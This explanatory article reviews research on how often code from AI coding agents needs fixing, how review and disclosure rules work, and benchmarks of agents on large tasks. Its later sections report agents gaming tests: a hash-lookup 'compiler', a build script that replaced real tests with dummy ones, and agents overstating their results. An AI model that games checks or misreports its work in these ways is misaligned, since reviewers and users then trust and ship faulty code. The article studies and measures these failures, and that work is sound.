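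The labels were more reliable for Devin. Among the audited pull requests used in the survival study, Devin had made substantial changes in 98.4% of those labeled as its own, compared with 82.8% for agents such as Copilot and Codex.

The audit covered only pull requests labelled as agents' work. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that some of those labelled human will contain undeclared AI-written code, and they cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of developers used AI tools or planned to. Undeclared use makes agents and people look more alike than they are. For example, if 6% of agents' changes and 4% of people's changes later need a bug fix, the true ratio is 1.5. If a quarter of the changes labelled human came from agents, the human rate would appear to be 4.5% and the ratio would fall to 1.33.

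### A register of AI-linked vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* applies the whole chain to security flaws. By 24 March 2026, it had linked 78 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to AI-written code and rated 43 of them critical or high. One of the 78, in a program called MyTube, let someone gain administrator rights without logging in. The project attributes the flawed code to Claude Code.

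Vibe Security Radar starts from public security advisories, finds the commit that fixed each flaw, and uses `git blame` to trace the flaw to an earlier commit. It checks that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as co-author lines and bot email addresses. A language model then examines whether the commit caused the flaw. This last check should remove many false matches, but it can't recover a flaw that an earlier step missed.

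The earlier steps probably miss a lot. Of the 46,831 advisories the lab had scanned, only 24% had a fix it could start from. Some fixes will only add a missing check, so `git blame` has nothing to trace. Others will lead to AI-written code with no sign of its origin. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, on the project OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories. The project seemed to be largely AI-written, but someone had removed most of the traces, so the lab could confirm only about 20.

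Zhao calls the count of 78 a lower bound and says it should not be read as a ratio, so dividing it by 46,831 to get 0.17% does not give the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of 6, 15 and 35 for January to March 2026. Agents may have introduced more flaws over those months, but the count would also rise if more projects kept the co-author line or people found flaws faster.

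### Disclosure rules

Projects could make tracing much easier by recording where code came from when they accept it. Linux kernel developers have done part of this since October 2013 by adding a "Fixes:" line to bug fixes. The line names the commit that introduced the bug, which is why researchers use the kernel to test SZZ.

With version 7.0, the kernel also adopted a rule on AI. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a contribution made with AI help should carry a line in this form:

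```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

Only a person, not an agent, may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

If everyone followed both rules, a researcher could trace a fix to the commit that introduced the bug and see whether an AI had helped, without using SZZ or guessing from branch names. But the AI rule relies on contributors to be honest. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) says that Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written policy, made no commitment to enforce it.

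The line has also become less informative. In July, Brauner (2026), in the patch *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models advertises their makers and adds little of use. A later copy of the Linux kernel documentation has the short form. This form still separates assisted code from the rest, but researchers can no longer use it to compare models. At least one maintainer was deleting these lines before applying contributions, according to an email accompanying the patch, so researchers would count that code as human-written.

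### Whether the agent took a shortcut

Neither version of the kernel's line records what the agent was told or what it knew. If an investigator correctly traces the shop's missing check for repeated orders to an agent's commit, only the session record could show whether a summary had dropped the requirement halfway through the session, or the agent had noticed the requirement, seen that no test covered it and skipped it.

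A project that wants to be able to trace a bug to an agent's shortcut has to save the agent's session before anyone discovers the bug. The most useful parts would be the user's messages, any summaries, the commands the agent ran and its final report. Saving the request separately would help even if the agent's reasoning were unavailable, because it would at least show what the agent had to build. But sessions can contain passwords and customers' data, so a public project can't simply attach them to its commits.

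### Amazon's outages and the question of responsibility

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dispute over AI's part in them. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. CNBC reported that a senior executive had written that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

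Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies reports that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

Some of these claims are compatible. A change can be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, and the deleted reference covered a longer period than the week Amazon describes. But the claims don't establish how large a part AI played overall, and outsiders have no public repository to check. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells AI coding tools.

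If Amazon's account is right, the AI contributed only advice, so the tracing methods above would lead to a commit or command under the engineer's name, with no sign of an agent.

Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let a user's error spread more widely than they should have. But by Amazon's own account, an outdated wiki page, an AI tool that relied on it and an engineer who trusted the tool also contributed to the outage. Correcting any one of these four problems might have prevented the outage or made it smaller, so calling one of them the cause is partly a judgement about who should have acted differently.

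The same is true when an agent writes the code. An investigator might trace the shop's double charges to an agent's commit, but the owner chose to delegate the work, and a programmer may have approved the result without comparing it with the request. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew and how much time they had. The kernel's rule decides this in advance by making the human submitter fully responsible, however much of the code an agent wrote.

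A team that wants to prevent the next failure may gain more from changing what people do than from working out how much the agent is to blame. When responding to reports about an earlier incident involving its coding tool Kiro, Amazon pointed to misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool. It added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to its live systems.

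## How often merged agent code needs fixing

Tracing deals with one bug at a time, so researchers count fixes across thousands of merged changes to learn whether agents' code needs fixing more often than people's. A fix is a better sign of a defect than just any later edit to the code, because it means somebody decided the code was wrong.

The count still includes only the defects that someone finds. Suppose 10% of agents' changes and 5% of people's changes contain a defect, and a project finds 40% of the agents' defects and 80% of the people's. It will then fix 4% of each group's changes, and the two groups will look equally reliable.

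### Lines changed by bug fixes

Xia and Miller followed code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They started with 2,860 projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, and kept mainly those where agents had contributed for at least three months. For each added line, they found the commit that later changed or deleted it and classified that commit's purpose.

| Type of later change | Hazard ratio, agent lines to human lines | 95% confidence interval |
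|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Agent-written lines of code had more corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, and fewer changes of other kinds, such as formatting and updates to build settings. There was no clear difference in changes overall.

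Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. Some of the changed lines were not faulty, because programmers often rewrite sound code around a bug when they fix it.

Xia and Miller also checked each commit with security scanners, which can flag flaws that nobody has noticed. Per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. A warning is not always a real flaw, but this comparison doesn't depend on how hard each project's developers looked for bugs.

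A separate analysis compared the share of a project's code written by agents with the share of the next month's commits that were corrective. When the agents' share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was corrective were about 8% higher. Commits written by people showed a similar increase, which is hard to explain if projects that use agents more are simply fixing more bugs because agents make fixing easier.

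### Pull requests followed by a fix

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted pull requests instead of lines. They took merged agent pull requests from AIDev and looked for a later pull request that met four conditions:

1. The project merged it within 30 days of the first one.
2. AIDev's labels describe it as a fix.
3. It changed at least one file that the first one had changed.
4. At least one of those shared files was more than boilerplate, such as a changelog or a generated file.

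Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix. But two pull requests can change the same file for unrelated reasons, so two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later pull request fixed the specific change made by the earlier one. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the remaining pairs. A researcher checked 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes and agreed with 54.

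Only 203 of the agent pull requests (4.5%) had a verified fix, about a fifth of those with a candidate fix. Relying on shared files alone to identify fixes would have produced a count about five times as high.

To compare agents with people, the researchers used the same period for both. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones, a difference of a little over one per 100. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of rates.)

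The Devin-like product that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests, though not necessarily in the same session. People opened 27.4%. A person may well have found the bug and asked the agent to repair it, so the 69.6% isn't evidence that agents notice their own mistakes.

Both the 69.6% and the 1.62 may be inflated because the researchers looked for fixes only among the agent and human pull requests in their own collections. AIDev contains only a sample of human pull requests, so the search probably missed many fixes made by people. Since people made 89.1% of the verified fixes to human pull requests, missing them would mostly have lowered the human rate.

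By other counts, agents do less of the maintenance on their own code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to lines written by agents. Rahman and colleagues counted all commits that modified agent code, whatever the reason, and found that people made 87.7% of them. These figures measure different work, so they can all be right, but the 69.6% isn't a sign that agents will do most of a team's maintenance.

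Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for early signs that an agent's pull request would need a fix. Among pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. Having ten times as many lines changed after the agent's first submission was associated with only 1.3 times the odds. Many commits can mean that the task was hard, that reviewers kept finding faults, or that the agent kept patching its code until the tests passed.

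Review activity was a less consistent predictor of later fixes. Across all repositories, pull requests that later needed a fix had slightly less review activity than the others. But within a repository, ten times as much review activity was associated with 2.4 times the odds of a fix. Reviewers probably comment more on code that is already causing problems, so the within-repository result is not a reason to review less.

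### How the label on a commit changes the result

Xia and Miller's finding depends on which commits count as fixes. Their program decides this without examining the changed code. It first applies rules based on the types of file changed, prefixes such as "fix:" and keywords in the commit's subject line. If the rules give no clear answer, a language model reads the full commit message and the names of the changed files.

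Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own 215 repositories with two sets of labels. The hazard ratio for corrective changes, comparing agent code with human code, was 0.68 when keyword rules came first and 1.37 with labels from language models. Agent code therefore appeared to need fewer fixes under the first set of labels and more under the second, but neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and 0.14).

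Labels alone can reverse the result. Suppose a project has 1,000 lines written by agents and 1,000 written by humans, and one commit, titled "fix: code style", only adjusts spacing.

| Commits | Agent lines changed | Human lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug fixes | 30 | 20 |
| "fix: code style" | 0 | 20 |

Counting only the real bug fixes gives 30 / 20, or 1.5 times as many fixes to agent lines. A keyword rule that counts both rows gives 30 / 40, or 0.75.

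In lingo.dev, a translation tool, a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The keyword rules classified it as corrective because of its "fix:" prefix, while two of three language models classified it as an improvement to working code. Across the whole collection, the rules marked 584 commits as corrective that all three models classified as something else. Another 57 commits were marked corrective by all three models but not by the rules.

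Rahman and colleagues classified 618 commits by hand to test whether keyword rules or language models labelled them better. They measured agreement with kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models about 0.7. Two people who labelled the same commits scored 0.68 with each other, so the models did about as well as a second person.

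The model labels therefore deserve more weight. Their ratio of 1.37 is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49 but too uncertain to confirm that earlier finding. After Rahman and colleagues corrected for the models' errors, fixes still made up a similar share of the commits modifying each kind of code: 24.8% for code from supervised assistants such as Copilot, 26.1% for Devin's code and 23.1% for people's, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

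Xia and Miller's rules scored 0.94 against one researcher's labels for 100 commits, so they may be much better than the rules Rahman and colleagues tested. But the sample is small, and the score is far above the agreement between the two people in Rahman and colleagues' study, perhaps because Xia and Miller's categories or commits were easier to label. Running the language models on Xia and Miller's commits would be a more direct test.

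This problem affects Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result less, because they checked whether each candidate repaired the earlier change. They found higher odds for agents, which gives some independent support for the direction of Xia and Miller's result, but the missing human fixes make the size of the difference doubtful.

### Review of agents' pull requests

Xia and Miller also tested whether six project characteristics could explain why agent code changed much sooner than human code in some projects but not in others. The clearest association was with the share of pull requests merged without review. For each 10-point increase in that share, the hazard ratio for agent code was about 6% higher.

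This is weak evidence that review helps. The ratio covers changes of any kind, not just bug fixes, and the comparison is between whole projects, so it doesn't show that the unreviewed pull requests were the ones whose code changed. The interval for going from full review to none is 1.01 to 3.04, which barely excludes no effect. The six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation. The paper says that weak testing was also associated with higher ratios, but its estimate has the opposite sign. Projects that changed more test files had higher ratios for agent code, though the association wasn't statistically significant.

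How much of agents' work gets reviewed also depends on what counts as review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined AIDev pull requests, including ones that projects never merged, and found that 61.4% had no recorded review of any kind. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite that figure as the share without human review, but it leaves out the many pull requests that only AI tools reviewed.

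| | All agent pull requests | Agent pull requests in projects with both | Human pull requests in projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Overall, a person reviewed only about one in six agent pull requests. But in projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing each almost equally often. Much of the low overall rate seems to come from projects that review little, not from reviewers ignoring agents' work.

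The reviews differed more in content. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an agent, such as a request to rerun a test, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the only person who examines an agent's pull request is most often the one who asked for it. This person didn't write the code, so they can look at it afresh, but they may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

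Organisations that develop AI report more human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and counts only formal reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had such a review. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests written with AI.

### A company that doubled its output

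Unlike open-source projects, companies have managers who can set targets and developers who see the same code every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Hao He also led the earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor.

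The company's developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That share should have risen if AI had caused many obvious breakages.

The number of failures can rise even if their share stays stable, because the total is growing. He and colleagues estimated how much the number of pull requests of each type had grown per developer at the level of AI use in April 2026.

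| Type of pull request | Growth per developer |
|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times |
| New features | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| Reverts | 1.4 times |

Bug fixes grew faster than features. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have needed more repairs. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell which.

In the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers in the study were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This test is coarse because it would miss a colleague's fix and doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same code.

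Reverts are also a poor measure of latent defects. Teams revert changes that break something badly, usually soon after the merge. If the cable-clip shop's programmer finds 0.09 in the discount rule, they will correct the number and keep the rest of the change.

The company's review process also changed during the study. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. With fewer people reading the code, some defects that a person would once have caught may have gone unnoticed. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that they can't rule out defects, incidents or maintenance costs that their measures miss.

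### Which agents the results describe

The studies overlap less than their shared subject suggests.

| Study | Agents | Period | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Several, counted as one group | May 2025 to May 2026 | 182 open-source repositories |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code | Agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 | 891 popular open-source repositories |
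| Rahman and colleagues | The same five, mostly Copilot, Codex and Devin | Merged before August 2025, followed to December 2025 | 215 open-source repositories |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, with in-house agents near the end | January 2024 to April 2026 | One company |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' 4.5% figure covers agents from the first half of 2025, and only 63 of the pull requests behind it came from Claude Code. Xia and Miller's data are more recent, but they combine code from different agents and from models released over a year, so they can't show whether the gap between agents and people is narrowing.

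None of these studies identifies shortcuts as the reason for the fixes. The researchers worked from code, commit messages and pull requests, without the agents' session records. People may also give agents different tasks than they keep for themselves, and some tasks produce more bugs no matter who does them.

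## Whether larger tasks hide more failures

Besides choosing an agent, a team decides how large a task to give it. The cable-clip shop's owner could ask for one pricing function or for the whole ordering system. If the code passes every visible test in both cases, is a larger share of the ordering system broken than of the pricing function?

A larger program will usually contain more hidden faults because it has more features. If each feature has a 1% chance of a fault that the visible tests miss, a program with 10 features has about a 10% chance of having at least one such fault, and a program with 100 features has a 63% chance. But on average, 1% of the features are faulty in both programs. If that share also rises with size, passing the visible tests is weaker evidence that any given feature works in a large program than in a small one.

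### SpecBench's two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 programming tasks. They range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, most of which check a single feature. The held-out tests combine those features, as real users would. The specification warns the agent to expect this, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

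The reward hacking gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

```
gap = visible pass rate - held-out pass rate
```

One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language. The visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might run a query that does all three:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, AVG(employees.salary)
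FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING AVG(employees.salary) > 60000;
```

One agent's database failed on queries like one for every department with an average salary above 60,000, because its grouping code couldn't find columns from the joined table. The database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

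Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and several other models in an open-source agent. Visible scores were close to 100% for nearly every combination, but held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

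The paper's abstract gives the increase as 28 points without saying that it applies to the 90th percentile, so it reads like a figure for the typical run. The average gap also grew with size, but the paper doesn't give a rate. The trend has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. There were roughly 2,000 runs but only eight or nine tasks above 25,000 lines. (The paper counts 30 tasks in total and lists 31.) A few unusually difficult large tasks could therefore strongly affect the slope.

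### The lookup-table compiler and longer searches

One of the largest gaps came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" calculated a hash (a short code derived from the text) of each program, looked it up in the table and produced code that printed the saved output. This is the same trick as the shop's stored prices. The compiler passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones, and it would fail on the first new program anyone tried to compile.

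The agent had already written a real compiler in the same run, a 7,900-line program that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But the run used AIDE, a search program that has an agent write many versions and favours those with the highest scores on the visible tests. Under that rule, AIDE discarded the compiler, which was the better program, and selected the lookup table the agent had also written.

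Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps, and the worst gaps often grew too. The paper also includes an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The share of tasks that showed a speed-up in the isolated test but not when the code ran as part of a full training job rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

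That increase is weaker evidence than it looks. A task could be counted only if its isolated test had improved, and more tasks will have improved after 100 steps than after 10. A real speed-up can also disappear in a full training job if the code accounts for little of the total running time.

### Why features fail in combination

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because features can interact in many more ways in a larger program. A program with *n* features needs *n* tests to check each feature alone, but it has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features.

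| Features | Tests of single features | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |

In the shop's program, the discount rule and the spreadsheet upload could each work correctly but fail when combined. If a customer's spreadsheet lists 30 clips on one row and 30 on another, and the upload prices each row separately, the customer doesn't get the discount for 60 clips.

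The number of pairs explains why a large program can contain so many untested combinations, but not why a larger share of the held-out tests would fail. If 2% of all pairs are faulty, the program with 10 features has about one faulty pair and the program with 100 has 99, but a test that combines two features fails 2% of the time in both.

The share of failures would rise if the tests for larger programs combined more features. A test that uses five features involves 10 pairs, so it would fail about 18% of the time. The share would also rise if large programs depended more on a common design that the agent never built. The SQL database had this problem, because its parts had no shared way to keep track of columns.

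### Other explanations for the trend

SpecBench's larger programs also have far fewer visible tests for their size.

| Size of reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000–25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The trend may therefore be partly due to programs growing while their test suites don't. A company with a 45,000-line program would probably have more than 54 tests.

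When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They conclude that some combinations are hard to program, which means part of the gap comes from the agents' inability to write the code.

The kind of task also changes with size. Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines are in Python, while all those over 25,000 are in C or Go. The large tasks include compilers, databases and an operating system, in which most parts depend on one another. A large collection of independent tools might have a much smaller gap.

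Some held-out tests also check requirements that the visible tests don't cover. On the compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the paper describes the visible tests as covering ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would score 80% on the held-out tests, 20 points below its score on the visible tests, even if it combined features correctly and the agent hadn't cheated.

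Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outside the benchmark, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid code. The 14.5-point gap between the two pass rates is well below the median of 55 points for agents using AIDE on the same task, even though the program is larger than any of the reference solutions. However, the comparison favors the compiler because its developers had used GCC's "torture" tests, and 150 of the held-out tests come from that collection. If the compiler passed all 150, its gap on the rest is about 31 points.

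Some held-out tests may also be too strict. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, partly for this reason. SpecBench's reference solutions show that it is possible to pass its tests, but not that the specifications contain everything an agent needs to know. Details are easier to leave out of a specification for an operating system than one for a JSON parser.

### Gaming or inability

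Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as gaming, but when they read the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. In the case of the SQL database, they say the agent was not deliberately cheating. The measure is useful, but on this evidence its name, "reward hacking gap", is misleading.

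Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were about the same. A weaker model may be less able to design a large program, or it may take shortcuts more often because its honest attempts fail. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Three of the four researchers also helped create AIDE, and their company, Weco AI, works on agent search methods, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of search method matters. But they report AIDE's worst result prominently and conclude that the model affects the gap more than the search method does.

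### Cheating on long tasks

There is still good reason to expect more cheating on larger tasks, because honest work takes more effort as a task grows, while a lookup table for 50 tests takes about the same effort whatever the size of the program. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Marathon* that attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task.

Their benchmark has 20 tasks that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, in the language Rust. They tested 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each task, and had an AI judge examine the records of all 1,300 runs.

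The agent took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8% of the runs, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work that contained a deliberate way around the tests. None of the 132 earned any reward. On the Kubernetes task, which requires at least 3,000 passing tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a build script that emptied the existing test files and added 3,005 dummy tests. The benchmark's checks detected the tampering.

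Among the models with the most runs, the rate of submitted cheating ranged from 26.0% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. All the tasks were long, so this difference can't be due to length.

The zero successes show that the benchmark's defences worked against cheating the judge could recognise, but the passing programs could still be unsound. Desai and colleagues note that their audit would miss an agent that quietly fitted its code to the visible tests, so their rates are lower bounds. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) proposes a measure closer to the question here, the share of passing runs that are unearned, including those without confirmed cheating.

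Honest agents also overestimated their work on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. It ran its own version of the tests, got 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted the work. The hidden official tests were stricter and caught the fault because they included cases that its version had wrongly accepted. A team that relied on the agent's own test run would have merged the faulty code.

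SWE-Marathon has no short tasks for comparison, but Thaman (2026) varied task length in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Agents worked through chains of up to seven linked tasks, such as finding errors in a log and then looking up the matching records. Cheating generally became more common as the chains got longer, but the rise was uneven, with a jump at a chain length of five that Thaman attributes to the structure of the tasks. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so one case of cheating changes its rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

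Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat. If the chance is 1.5% at every step, 3% of two-step chains and 10% of seven-step chains will contain cheating, even though the agent is no more inclined to cheat on the longer ones. Some of the cheating Thaman counted produced correct answers, for instance when an agent copied them from a file it wasn't supposed to use.

### Newer models on tasks of 4 to 18 hours

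More recently, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks ranged from speeding up a database to designing an electric aircraft. Agents could test their work on some cases, and the researchers then scored it on hidden ones. The scale ran from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for the estimated best achievable result.

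On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both sets, they used the same rule for each, and models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in only 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), so cheating can't explain most of that difference. This is the best evidence that current models can score much lower on hidden cases in long tasks even without cheating. But the researchers chose tasks that were difficult for leading models, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary projects. A lower score also doesn't always mean a defect, since a program can be correct on the hidden cases but slower.

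Extra time helped more here than in SpecBench. All six models tested with different time limits got higher hidden scores with more time. Visible scores were also a reasonable guide to which attempt to keep. For the strongest models, picking the attempt with the highest hidden score out of eight added 14 to 18 points, and picking by visible score kept about half of that gain. The lookup-table compiler is therefore an extreme example of what can go wrong when a search keeps the version with the best visible score.

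When Cole and colleagues asked the agents to predict their hidden scores, the predictions were on average 21 points too high. A team that asks an agent whether a large piece of work is ready should expect an overconfident answer, even from an agent that isn't trying to hide anything.

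## How long defects stay undiscovered as tasks and delegation grow

A large task can leave more hidden faults in a program without making each one harder to find. How long a fault stays hidden depends mostly on how much people use the program after acceptance, how often they reach the faulty part, and whether anyone realises that the result is wrong.

### Discovery as a rate

Multiplying these three quantities gives the rate at which people discover a defect:

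```
discovery rate = runs per day
                 × share of runs that trigger the defect
                 × chance that someone notices the failure
```

The average discovery lag is 1 divided by this rate.

| Runs per day | Share that trigger the defect | Chance of notice | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 27 years |
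| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 10 days |

Very different defects can have the same lag. Suppose the cable-clip shop takes 50 orders a day, and a missing discount makes the price wrong on a fifth of them. The fault occurs ten times a day, but only one affected customer in a hundred notices and complains. That gives 50 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.1 complaints a day, so the average lag is again 10 days.

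People take ten days on average to find such a defect. If the rate of discovery stays constant, they find half of these defects within a week, and 5% are still hidden after a month.

The model also assumes that each run is an independent chance to trigger the defect. But a program that processes the same sort of file every night may fail on the first night or never. The failure rate can also change suddenly, as it would when the shop adds a second server and the job scheduler starts sending duplicate emails.

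Many faults in real software seem to cause failures only rarely. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, used service records to estimate how often the faults in nine IBM products caused failures. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running time. Only about 2% would do so at least once every five years. A company running the program on one computer might well never encounter a fault from the rarest group, but if 5,000 customers run it all year, one of them will hit that fault about once a year.

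Later research measured how long faults stay in the code. Chou, Yang and colleagues (2001) found in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* that bugs remained in the Linux kernel for an average of 1.8 years before someone fixed them. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) found an average of about four years for security flaws in open-source projects. The average ranged from about two years in the Chromium browser to seven in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. These times run from introduction to repair, so they are somewhat longer than the time to discovery, but they leave out flaws that nobody has found.

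People wrote nearly all of that code, and long delays in discovering defects were normal before coding agents existed. Agents may leave a different mix of common and rare faults.

### More defects, same average lag

Suppose a program has ten defects, and people find each after 10 days on average. Initially they find about one defect a day, so the first turns up after about a day. With nine left, the next takes another 10/9 days on average. The last takes 10 more days on average after the ninth is found, and finding all ten takes about 29 days.

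| Defects in the program | First found after | Last found after | Average lag per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10 | 1 day | 29 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 52 days | 10 days |

The defects are equally hard to find in every row. The larger program still has its first failure sooner and takes longer to become free of faults, so neither of those times measures how hard the defects are to find.

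A larger program can still lengthen the average lag because each feature is used less often. If the program has ten times as many features but the same number of users, each feature gets about a tenth as many runs, and a 10-day lag becomes 100 days.

Faults that appear only when features are combined take even longer to surface. If a tenth of the shop's orders come from spreadsheets and a tenth qualify for a discount, only one order in a hundred involves both, assuming the two are unrelated. SpecBench's larger programs failed more of its held-out tests, which combine features, so the extra faults in large programs may often be of this kind. However, SpecBench didn't measure how long faults took to surface, and a popular program may have enough users for these faults to show up just as soon.

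### Reading less of the code

Delegated scope is how much work and how many decisions an agent is given before a person examines the result. It often grows with the task, but a team can also increase it by reviewing less of the same work.

Suppose an agent's work contains ten quick defects, which take an average of 10 days to surface, and two slow ones, which take an average of 1,000 days. A careful reader would catch eight of the quick defects and neither of the slow ones.

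| | Quick defects accepted | Slow defects accepted | Total | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the code | 2 | 2 | 4 | 505 days |
| Nobody reads the code | 10 | 2 | 12 | 175 days |

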